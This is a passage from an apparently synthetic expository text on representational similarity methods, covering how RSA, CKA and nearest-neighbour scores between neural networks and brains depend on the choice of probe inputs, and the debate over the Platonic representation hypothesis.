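If all twenty crossed objects appeared on white backgrounds, the researcher can test the effect of the background by repeating the comparison with other backgrounds. The same step works for any property that all inputs in a probe set share. The researcher changes only the probe set and keeps the model, the reference and the measure fixed.

Repeating the comparison on other kinds of input can change both the models' scores and their ranking. A model's score might fall from 0.6 on photographs to 0.3 on line drawings. If every model's score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In most studies that have repeated comparisons, rankings changed less than scores, but neither was fully stable.

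### One image set behind more than 35 papers

Visual neuroscientists have often skipped this step. Grootswagers and Robinson (2021), in *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, went through the citations of two influential papers and found more than 35 publications that had reused their images or brain recordings. One of the two papers compared humans with monkeys, and the other tracked how the human brain's response to an object develops over time. Both used the same 92 cut-out pictures. Dujmović and colleagues also used these pictures as the test images in their fourth study.

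The picture set has faults that analyzing it further is unlikely to correct. Its categories include a picture of hair under human bodies and a wolf figurine under animate objects. Many of the animate pictures show faces, which look more alike than the inanimate objects do. Grootswagers and Robinson suggest that this could explain why studies with these pictures so often find a sharp division between animate and inanimate objects in the brain. The division is less prominent in studies that controlled for visual differences between the categories.

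These 92 images are a single sample, no matter how many papers analyse them. Grootswagers and Robinson worry that, because journals prefer positive results, methods that happen to work on these images accumulate in the literature. They don't dispute any particular finding, and they note that some of the papers checked their conclusions on other data. They accept that benchmarks have to reuse data, since models can only be compared fairly on the same test, but they advise against relying on this set alone even for benchmarks. They recommend treating existing data as a pilot study and collecting new recordings with different stimuli.

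### Real and artificial objects in the human brain

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 image networks with the human brain on several kinds of picture. The brain data came from three experiments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen:

- In the first experiment, six people saw eight categories of real objects, such as faces, cats, chairs and scissors. They saw the original images and also versions with contrast, brightness and spatial detail equalised across the categories.
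- In the second, ten people saw six of these categories in their original form, with only the fine detail, and with only the coarse detail.
- In the third, six people saw the eight real categories and nine categories of computer-generated shapes that resembled no familiar object.

Each category had ten images. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam averaged the responses into one pattern per category, for six brain regions and for 6 to 11 layers of each network, and compared the patterns with RSA. Averaging reduces noise but leaves few pairwise distances to correlate (28 for eight categories, 15 for six and 36 for nine).

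They first tested a finding from earlier studies, that a network's early layers best match early visual areas and its late layers best match later ones. In the first experiment, this held for 10 of the 14 networks on the original images and 11 on the equalised ones. In the second, it held for 13 on the original images, 13 on the fine detail and 8 on the coarse detail. In the third, it held for 8 on the real objects and 8 on the artificial ones. Seven networks showed the pattern on every set of images.

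They then measured how much of each region's dissimilarity matrix the best layer could account for. They divided the correlation between the layer and the region by the lower estimate of the noise ceiling and squared the result. A correlation of 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.8, for example, gives $(0.6/0.8)^2$, or 56% of the explainable variance. This measure changed with the images:

| Images | Early visual areas | Higher object areas |
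|---|---|---|
| Real objects, original or filtered | Several networks reached the ceiling | No network reached it, and the best captured about 60% |
| Artificial objects | No network reached the ceiling in V1 or V2 | All but one network fell short |

The change in the early areas is more surprising. In the first experiment, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 all matched V1, V2 and V3 up to the ceiling on the original real objects. A researcher with only those images might have concluded that these networks were complete models of early vision.

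The evidence is stronger for some networks than for others. "Reached the ceiling" here means that the shortfall was not statistically significant, and a test with six participants can miss a real shortfall. The clearest evidence is the drop from real to artificial objects within the third experiment. This drop was significant for VGG-16 in V1 (p = 0.003, after correction for multiple tests) but only marginal for AlexNet (p = 0.062).

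Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam argue that the comparison is fair even though the networks trained on photographs of real objects. The people had no experience of the artificial shapes either, and two systems with the same underlying representation should respond alike to unfamiliar images. They suggest that the networks grouped the shapes mainly by their local parts, whereas the higher areas of the brain also used overall shape. If so, photographs of real objects may hide the difference because local parts and overall shape usually vary together. Training one network on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make it more similar to the brain.

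All 14 networks date from 2021 or earlier and were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The percentages therefore do not carry over to current models. More generally, the conclusion about the order of the layers held when the images changed, but the conclusion that there was a complete match in early visual areas did not.

### Predicting brain responses to unfamiliar images

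Several groups have since run similar tests on models that predict brain responses with a fitted linear mapping. They fit the mapping on one kind of image, then test its predictions on held-out images of the same kind (in-distribution) and on images of a different kind (out-of-distribution).

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested 38 networks against recordings from V4, an intermediate visual area, in three macaques. They fitted the weights on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, then tested them on similar images and on synthetic patterns with no nameable object. Predictions from ResNet50, a standard image network, correlated above 0.6 with the actual responses for 85% of the neurons on the object images, but only 38% on the synthetic patterns.

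This kind of drop could occur because the network's representations lack something the brain uses, or because they contain it but the fitted weights combine it wrongly. To find out which, Ren and Bashivan fitted the weights on the synthetic patterns instead. Predictions for other synthetic patterns improved, but the new weights barely transferred to the object images. The network could therefore support fairly good predictions for either kind of image, but each kind needed its own weights. RSA has no weights to fit, so poorly fitted weights can't explain the drop that Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found.

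Even small differences between ordinary photographs can lower the score. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded the responses of seven macaques to 8,233 natural images. They sorted the images by a simple property such as hue, contrast or colour saturation, held out the quarter with the highest values, and fitted the weights on the rest. On the held-out quarter, eight networks explained between 20% and 66% as much variance as they did on randomly held-out images. These are ratios of squared correlations, so in the worst case the correlation itself was still about 45% as high.

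Madan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the size of the drop. They represented each image by its activity in a network trained to recognise objects, and measured how far each test image was from its nearest training image:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\left(1-\frac{t_i\cdot s_k}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert s_k\rVert}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ is the representation of test image $i$, and $s_k$ is that of training image $k$. Predictions tended to be worse when this average distance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.45 over all the splits by image property. A researcher can use the distance to detect that a new set is unlike the old one, but it leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

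The choice of images can also affect which model comes out ahead. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, extended the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used collection of brain scans from eight people who viewed more than 70,000 photographs between them. The same eight people returned to view 284 synthetic images, including noise, spiral patterns, single words and altered scenes. Gifford and colleagues fitted models on the original photographs and compared two pairs of networks:

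| Networks compared | On held-out photographs | On synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet better in early areas, the transformer better in higher areas (differences up to 10 percentage points) | The transformer better in both (up to 25 points) |
| ResNet50 and MoCo, which share a design but trained differently | ResNet50 better in higher areas, MoCo better in early areas (up to 5 points) | MoCo better in both (up to 10 points) |

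In each pair, the ranking reversed in one part of the visual cortex. The networks' scores also differed more on the synthetic images than on the photographs. Gifford and colleagues divided each score by the noise ceiling for its own images, so noise in the scans does not explain the lower scores. But the separate scanning session explains a little of the gap. When they fitted and tested on different sessions of the original dataset, the score on photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points.

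Ren and Bashivan found that, across 38 networks of varying quality, those with better predictions in-distribution tended to have better predictions out-of-distribution too. That trend can hold even when two networks with similar scores swap ranks out-of-distribution. Choosing between networks that close requires testing them on more than one kind of input.

Different models often get close scores on natural stimuli. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tested a broad family of vision models against human brain responses to natural videos and found many distinct models effectively equivalent. Instead of adding inputs, the paper proposes that a model of a brain region should also have to reproduce how strongly that region aligns with the brain's other regions.

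Failure on new kinds of stimuli may be avoidable. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* notes that models trained on natural videos usually struggle with synthetic stimuli, but reports success with a model of neural activity.

### Scores and rankings across 23 image datasets

The reference can also be another network, which makes repetition cheap because nobody has to enter a scanner. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models with one another on 23 image datasets. For each dataset they calculated linear CKA between every two models, which gives a list of 2,016 scores. They then correlated the lists from each pair of datasets:

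$$\rho(A,B)=\operatorname{corr}(s_A,\,s_B),$$

where $s_A$ lists the scores on dataset $A$ and $s_B$ the scores for the same pairs of models on dataset $B$. Over the 253 pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

Ciernik and colleagues describe the ordering of the model pairs as largely consistent across datasets. In their conclusion, however, they write that similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another". This second statement is about the scores themselves, which can change while the ordering stays the same. A correlation ignores any shift or rescaling that affects all the scores equally. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on everyday photographs, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on medical images. The correlation between the two lists is 1, but using the first pair's score on photographs to predict its score on medical images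 would give 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The ordering in the actual data was also far from perfect. If the scores on two datasets followed a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, two randomly chosen model pairs would change places with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

At the average correlation of 0.756 this is about 23%, and at one standard deviation below the average it is about 28%. A correlation of this size therefore supports broad statements about groups of models better than a statement about any two pairs. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity varied little between datasets, and pairs with intermediate similarity varied most. RSA and a version of CKA that emphasises nearby inputs gave similar average scores for the model pairs, so the pattern is probably not specific to linear CKA.

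The models' training made a large difference. Supervised models had learned to assign photographs to labelled categories, image-text models to match images with captions, and self-supervised models to solve tasks built from unlabelled images. The image-text models were the most similar to one another. The self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarities were the most consistent from one dataset to the next. Similarities between image-text and supervised models were the least consistent. Network size mattered somewhat more than network design, which mattered little.

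Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on labels or captions ties a model's features to particular categories, which may not occur in a new dataset. Another explanation they offer is that the layers they took from the self-supervised models may be further removed from the models' final task. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the training objective from those of the data.

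Similarities were also more consistent between datasets of the same type than between datasets of different types, and medical images and photographs of aircraft agreed poorly with almost every other dataset. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that the most consistent datasets share visual features, such as a natural object in the centre of the frame. If so, agreement between two such datasets is weak evidence that a ranking will hold on other datasets.

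The type of dataset also affected whether models with similar accuracy had similar representations. They usually did on datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on shared representations, may hold for some datasets but not others. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in a 2026 competition on representational alignment, gives a related example. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed easy distinctions between categories and exposed disagreements between network designs.

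Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) found that the similarity between two models changed when they used out-of-distribution images or images from a single class. Relative similarity, such as whether one model is closer to a second than to a third, changed little "for reasonable datasets". Klabunde and colleagues report in their survey that changing the input distribution significantly affected CKA scores, although similarities on the old and new inputs were still correlated.

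Researchers can also repeat the comparison on different inputs when they are studying another question. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models with similar representations cooperate better in games. They measured the similarity of 276 model pairs on four probe sets covering general text, two kinds of mathematics problem and questions about common misconceptions. The scores from general text agreed relatively poorly with those from one of the mathematics sets, so a study that used only general text could have sorted the pairs differently from one that used only that mathematics set.

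### Language models on controlled sentences

With text, researchers can change one property of a sentence and leave the rest alone. Wu and Khosla (2026) did this in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* to compare 16 language models, from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with up to seven billion parameters. They represented each sentence by averaging each model's activity over the sentence's words at the second-to-last layer.

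They began with 10,000 ordinary sentences from each of two collections of web text. RSA over all the pairs of sentences gave an average score of about 0.53 between models. To find out whether the models also agreed about which sentences are close neighbours, Wu and Khosla introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA. They rank all the distances in each model, as in ordinary RSA, but give each pair of sentences a weight $W_{ij}$:

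$$\text{NW-RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ is the rank of a distance in one model minus the weighted mean rank, and $\tilde v_{ij}$ is the same for the other model. In the simpler version, $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ covers the whole probe set, all the weights are 1 and the result is ordinary RSA.

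The score rose from about 0.10 with a neighbourhood of 50 sentences to about 0.31 with 2,000. A larger neighbourhood doesn't automatically give a higher score. In a simulation with 20 points in five classes, Wu and Khosla moved the classes around but kept the arrangement within each class. The local score was 1.00 and the global score only 0.14.

A local score of 0.10 still understates how much the models agree, because two unrelated models would score well below 0. If the models are unrelated and the neighbourhoods are tiny, half of the selected pairs are very close in the first model and at any distance in the second, and the reverse is true of the other half. With ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each model's ranks have a variance of 5/48 and their covariance is −1/16, so the correlation is −0.6.

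A second version of the method avoids this problem by using weights that fall gradually with distance:

$$W_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^A_{ij}+D^B_{ij}}{2\tau}\right).$$

A small $\tau$ gives more weight to nearby pairs. Because the weight is a product of one factor from each model, two unrelated models would score about 0. With these weights, Wu and Khosla found the same rise from local to global agreement. The models seem to agree less about close neighbours than about the broad arrangement of sentences, but the size of the gap depends on the weighting.

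Wu and Khosla next asked whether the models agree only because the sentences cover very different topics. They had a language model write groups of 50 sentences that share one property, with 150 groups for each of five properties, and a second language model checked the results. They calculated RSA within each group and averaged:

| What the sentences in a group share | RSA |
|---|---|
| The same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
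| The same meaning in different words | 0.50 |
| The same surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| The same relation between different people or things | 0.44 |
| The same grammatical form with different content | 0.33 |

The score was 0.48 over the varied sentences that served as starting points for the groups, so the models agreed about as well within most groups as across topics. This is compatible with the weaker agreement about close neighbours, because sentences that share a linguistic property need not lie close together in a model. The grammatical groups scored lowest on every measure and at every layer. They were also the hardest to write, accounting for more than half of the nearly 30,000 sentences that failed the checks.

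To find out which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on, Wu and Khosla introduced counterfactual RSA. They kept the ordinary dissimilarity matrix of model A and replaced that of model B with the distances between original and altered sentences:

$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\ f_B(g(x_j))\big).$$

Here $f_B$ gives model B's representation of a sentence, and $g$ is the alteration. They correlated this table with model A's matrix, leaving out the entries that pair a sentence with its own altered version. If the alteration makes no difference to model B, the score stays the same. A large drop means the agreement depended on whatever the alteration changed.

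Wu and Khosla tested four alterations on 750 sentence pairs each. Changing the logical scope, for instance from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", cut the score from 0.43 to 0.18. The score barely changed when they swapped who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", reversed the order of two sentences, or rearranged an embedded clause. Two measures based on fitted mappings gave the same ordering.

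Wu and Khosla infer that the agreement on event roles, sentence order and embedded clauses depends largely on shared words. The models may still represent who advised whom. The altered sentence about the president and the doctor may have moved in model B but stayed much closer to the original than to sentences about other subjects, in which case the order of the distances would hardly change. If every sentence in the set had been about presidents advising doctors, the same swap might have lowered the score considerably. The four alterations also used sentences from different collections, so part of the difference between their results may come from how varied each collection was. Averaging over the words of a sentence probably also makes word order harder to detect.

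The drop for logical scope also has another possible explanation, because replacing "nobody" with "a person" changes a word as well as the logic. But Wu and Khosla point out that the drop is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle layers. If the different words alone caused the drop, it should appear in full in the first layer.

In another test, one model received the original sentences and the other received a changed version. Agreement fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 when the second model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when it received the same words in random order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. Early layers seem to represent mainly which words are present, so a comparison there could lead to the opposite conclusion about whether agreement depends on meaning.

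Finally, Wu and Khosla gave both models the same increasingly unnatural inputs. Agreement was highest for natural sentences and about 0.48 for sentences with one word replaced by an invented one. It was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences with invented content words but ordinary grammar, and 0.31 for lists of invented words.

The last score, 0.31, can't come from a shared understanding of the input, because the input had no meaning. The models might be responding alike to spelling, to the length of the list, or to how they split unfamiliar words into pieces. A researcher should not simply subtract 0.31 from the score for natural sentences, because spelling and length may contribute differently when the words have meaning. But a score of 0.3 between two language models is not, by itself, evidence that they share concepts.

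### Reporting variation across probe sets

A researcher who repeats a comparison should choose the input sets before seeing any scores, and the sets should differ in ways that matter for the claim. One set each of photographs, drawings and artificial shapes provides a much stronger test than five sets of centred photographs. Each set should contain the same number of inputs, because that number can affect the score.

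The rule for choosing a layer also has to stay fixed. Ren and Bashivan found that the ResNet50 layer that best predicted a neuron was on average 1.29 layers later for synthetic patterns than for object images. If researchers choose the best layer separately for each set of inputs, they test whether some layer matches the reference on each kind of input. To test whether one particular layer matches on every kind, they should choose it on one set and use it for all the others.

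The report should then give every score separately, along with the noise ceiling for each set. In this invented example, three models have the following RSA scores against the same brain region:

| Probe set | Noise ceiling | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Line drawings | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

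The average scores, 0.44 for model A and 0.45 for model B, don't show that A is ahead on two sets and far behind on the third. The average also depends on how many sets of each kind the researcher included. A second set of photographs with the same scores would put A ahead, 0.48 to 0.47. The lowest score is often more informative, particularly if the model will be used on the kind of input that produced it.

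Each score needs its own margin of error. Resampling the inputs within a set shows only how much the score varies across inputs of that kind, so the researcher should report the spread between sets separately. When a study compares many models, the correlation between their scores on two sets is a useful summary of how well the ranking held, provided the scores appear beside it.

Model C comes last on all three sets. If the differences are larger than the margins of error, this supports choosing A or B over C for similar inputs. It is weaker evidence about a new kind of input, such as medical images, but gets stronger as the tested kinds become more varied. The order of A and B changes from set to set, so the choice between them depends on what the model will be used for.

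A stable ranking does not show that the best model is close to the reference. Even if B had led on all three sets with the scores in the table, it would have reached less than half of the ceiling on artificial shapes. A stable ranking also does not show that the models use the same features as the reference, because a mimic effect can persist if every set contains the same confound. Models can also share a fault that even a stable ranking would not reveal. For example, none of the 14 networks in Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's study fully matched V1 or V2 on the artificial objects.

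## Choosing how many inputs to use and how similar they are

A researcher using photographs must choose how many to use and how similar they should be. Ninety photographs could show ninety different kinds of object or ninety different terriers. The varied set tests whether two systems agree about broad categories, but a high score on it does not guarantee that they agree about the differences between individual dogs, which the terrier set tests.

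### How a broad category can dominate a score

Take two invented systems that both register whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck. System A also registers the object's size, system B also registers its colour, and size and colour are unrelated. Half of the photographs show cats ($c = 1$) and half show trucks ($c = -1$). Size $a$ and colour $b$ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within each category. The responses of the two systems are

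$$x = (Mc,\ a), \qquad y = (Mc,\ b),$$

where $M$ sets how far apart the categories lie compared with the details. Every column already has a mean of 0, so for $n$ photographs

$$X^{\mathsf T}X = Y^{\mathsf T}Y = n\begin{pmatrix} M^2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^{\mathsf T}X = n\begin{pmatrix} M^2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Putting these into the formula for linear CKA gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{n^2M^4}{n\sqrt{M^4+1}\;\, n\sqrt{M^4+1}} = \frac{M^4}{M^4+1}.$$

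CKA is 0.5 at $M = 1$, 0.94 at $M = 2$ and 0.988 at $M = 3$. If the researcher keeps only the cats, $c$ is the same for every photograph and centring removes it. That leaves only size and colour, which are unrelated, so CKA is 0.

Eight photographs are enough to check this and to try the other scores. Let there be four cats and four trucks, with every combination of $a = \pm 1$ and $b = \pm 1$ in each category, and let $M = 3$:

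| Score | All eight photographs | The four cats |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0 |
| RSA (Pearson) | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Fitted linear mapping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k = 3$ | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k = 1$ | 0 | 0 |

The four cats form a two-by-two grid of size and colour, and two unrelated systems score −0.5 on it under RSA. On the full set, nearest-neighbour overlap depends on $k$. With $k = 3$, the overlap is perfect because each input's nearest neighbours in both systems are the three other members of its category. With $k = 1$, the nearest neighbour is the category member of the same size in system A and the one of the same colour in system B. A small enough $k* therefore reveals the disagreement even in the full set, provided the set contains inputs this similar.

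### The dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis

The spacing of the inputs is central to a dispute about the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues, who proposed it, claim that capable networks converge on one shared representation, whatever kind of data they learned from. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to an image model and the captions to a language model, then measured the nearest-neighbour overlap at $k = 10$. More capable language models overlapped more with image models.

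In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but enlarged the gallery, the collection in which they looked for each query's neighbours under each model. They first used a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from a general web collection. The overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 with the smallest gallery to 0.008 with the largest. This means that an image and its caption went from sharing an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours to sharing one neighbour for about every 12 queries.

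The models had not changed, but the comparison had become more demanding, because ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. In a small gallery, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so the nearest item for both models is some other vehicle. In a large gallery, the image model's nearest item can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but they are different.

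Suppose two systems agree perfectly on 14 groups of equal size but order the items within each group independently. If a group has $g$ members and $k$ is smaller than $g$, the expected overlap is $k/(g-1)$. This is about 0.14 with 1,024 items, close to the real score, and about 0.00001 with 15 million. If $k$ instead grows with the gallery, so that $k = n/100$, the expected overlap stays at 0.14. Koepke and colleagues found that the real overlap was also stable at $k = n/100$.

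The real models scored 0.008 on the largest gallery, far more than 0.00001, so they share more than 14 broad groups. But some of that agreement may be trivial, because most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the large galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as two slightly different crops of one picture.

To check whether any two models would fail such a demanding test, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality, meaning the same kind of data. At $k = 1$, two sizes of one language model kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 as the gallery grew, and two sizes of one image model kept 0.35 to 0.45. The image-text overlap at $k = 1$ fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison, but image models from different families also kept much more overlap than the image-text pairs did. The image-text drop therefore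 reflects a real difference between the image and language models in which inputs are close neighbours.

Pairing each image with exactly one caption also favours agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with a collection of up to 12 generated images per caption. An image's nearest neighbours were then often other images of the same caption, while a caption's neighbours had to be different captions. As they added images, the overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. They treat this drop as a limitation of the overlap score rather than evidence of weaker alignment. The same problem would arise with a set of requests if one system received several paraphrases of each request and placed them together, while the other received only one version.

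They also looked for the source of the remaining agreement, using photographs from 1,000 labelled classes with long generated captions. RSA between an image model and a language model was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions of greatest variance in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. CKA changed by only 0.01, because those three directions carried 80% of its weight, although they held less than a third of either model's variance. As in the example of the cats and trucks, a few broad distinctions almost entirely determined the score.

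Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within single classes, RSA between image and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level between two image models, and for class averages it reached about 84%. Relative to two image models, then, image and language models agreed about as well on the structure within classes as on the structure between them.

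### Similarity by chance when inputs are few

Two unrelated systems can score well above 0 if there are few inputs and many units. Some units of one system will then vary together with units of the other by accident. CKA squares these accidental relationships before adding them up, so they cannot cancel. To find the chance level, one can shuffle the inputs of one system, so that its response to a cat sits beside the other system's response to a truck. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues give the average of linear CKA over all such shuffles:

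$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{p_X\,p_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad p = \frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the effective number of dimensions. It is close to 1 if a single direction holds nearly all the variance, and equals the number of directions if they all vary equally. For two unrelated systems with $d$ independent, equally variable units each, the chance level is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 units it would be:

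| Number of inputs | Chance level of linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

Real networks usually have lower chance levels than this, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. But wider networks can still look more similar simply because they are wider. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, however many units there are. RSA averages 0 over all shuffles because a correlation subtracts the mean distance. A debiased version of CKA also averages 0.

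In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose a correction that works for any score, which they call null calibration:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one system and compute the score again. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations).
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that separates the top 5% of all these scores, including the original, from the rest.
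4. Rescale the original score, so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 after correction. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. For two models with 30 layers each, that means 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, so the correction must also account for selecting the best one. Gröger and colleagues do this by applying each shuffle to all the layers at once and recording the highest score it produces.

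They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models on the same 1,024 items Huh and colleagues used. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near which others, but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They add that they report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence and do not prove or disprove it.

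Calibration removes the similarity that would arise even between unrelated systems, but it leaves coarse similarity in place. In a large set of cats and trucks, the calibrated CKA of systems A and B would still be close to 0.99, because both separate cats from trucks. When inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, a free shuffle breaks up the groups and can underestimate the chance level, so the researcher should shuffle in a way that keeps them intact.

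### Replies and a re-examination

The conclusion of Gröger and colleagues depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, they link all the inputs for each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that two models share. This agreement also grew with capability after calibration, but it weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match. They infer that models converge on global relations too, though much less on distances.

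Shi and colleagues replied to all of these studies in October 2026. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their data these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. Agreement between trees therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour overlap at $k = 1$.

They argue that the collapse in large galleries comes at least partly from keeping $k$ fixed, because ten neighbours cover shorter distances as the set becomes denser. They compared models on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. For 15 pairs of image and language models, the median overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew, but scores stayed nearly the same when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs. With $k$ fixed, each doubling of the set multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 for image-language pairs, 0.86 for pairs of image models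 and 0.99 for copies of a language model trained from different starting weights.

Koepke and colleagues explain the mechanism similarly, describing a fixed $k$ as an increasingly fine test. Shi and colleagues stress that 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement at different distances, so the lower score does not refute the higher one, while Koepke and colleagues stress that models with one shared representation would agree at every distance. Both points are sound, but the latter counts against the full hypothesis, because models of the same modality kept much of their agreement at short distances.

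Shi and colleagues' stronger objection to the calibration result is that when a study takes the best match over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the layers with the largest number of effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.31.

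In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In another, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, although Shi and colleagues had predicted a larger drop. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results also show that these trends are fragile. Two of the families had only three model sizes, and in a third family, normalising the representations differently reversed the trends of both CKA and overlap.

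A re-examination from November 2026 found that the trend also depends on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a recent image model. They responded to a finding by Koepke and colleagues that newer language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The correlation between a language model's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam and its overlap with the image model was:

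| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions written by people | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| Short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Short synthetic captions | 0.26 |

The shortened descriptions did almost as well as the full ones, so length alone does not explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues attribute it to how clean and informative the captions are. They found no significant correlation with accuracy on mathematics problems. On two collections with human-written captions, the overlap between image and language models was somewhat above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. But they used 1,024 items and $k = 10$ for all these results, so the trend they recovered concerns the closest 1% of items and does not resolve the disagreement about closer neighbours.

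Familiar inputs can also raise the score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) used common English words to compare language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. The overlap was higher for more frequent words. The paper suggests that this is because models learn rare words from fewer examples, which leaves more noise in their representations.

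These studies support a limited version of the hypothesis. Image and language models agree about broad groups of inputs far more than chance would predict, and more capable language models tend to agree more with image models when the captions are informative. The evidence is against a shared representation of fine distinctions across modalities, and Wu and Khosla's lower scores for close neighbours suggest that even language models agree less about details. Researchers have not settled whether the overall arrangement of distances is converging.

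### Treating the inputs as a sample

Resampling the inputs with replacement shows how much a score depends on which ones the researcher happened to pick. In an experiment with people, the choice of participants matters too, so Schütt and colleagues resample both inputs and participants in a two-factor bootstrap.

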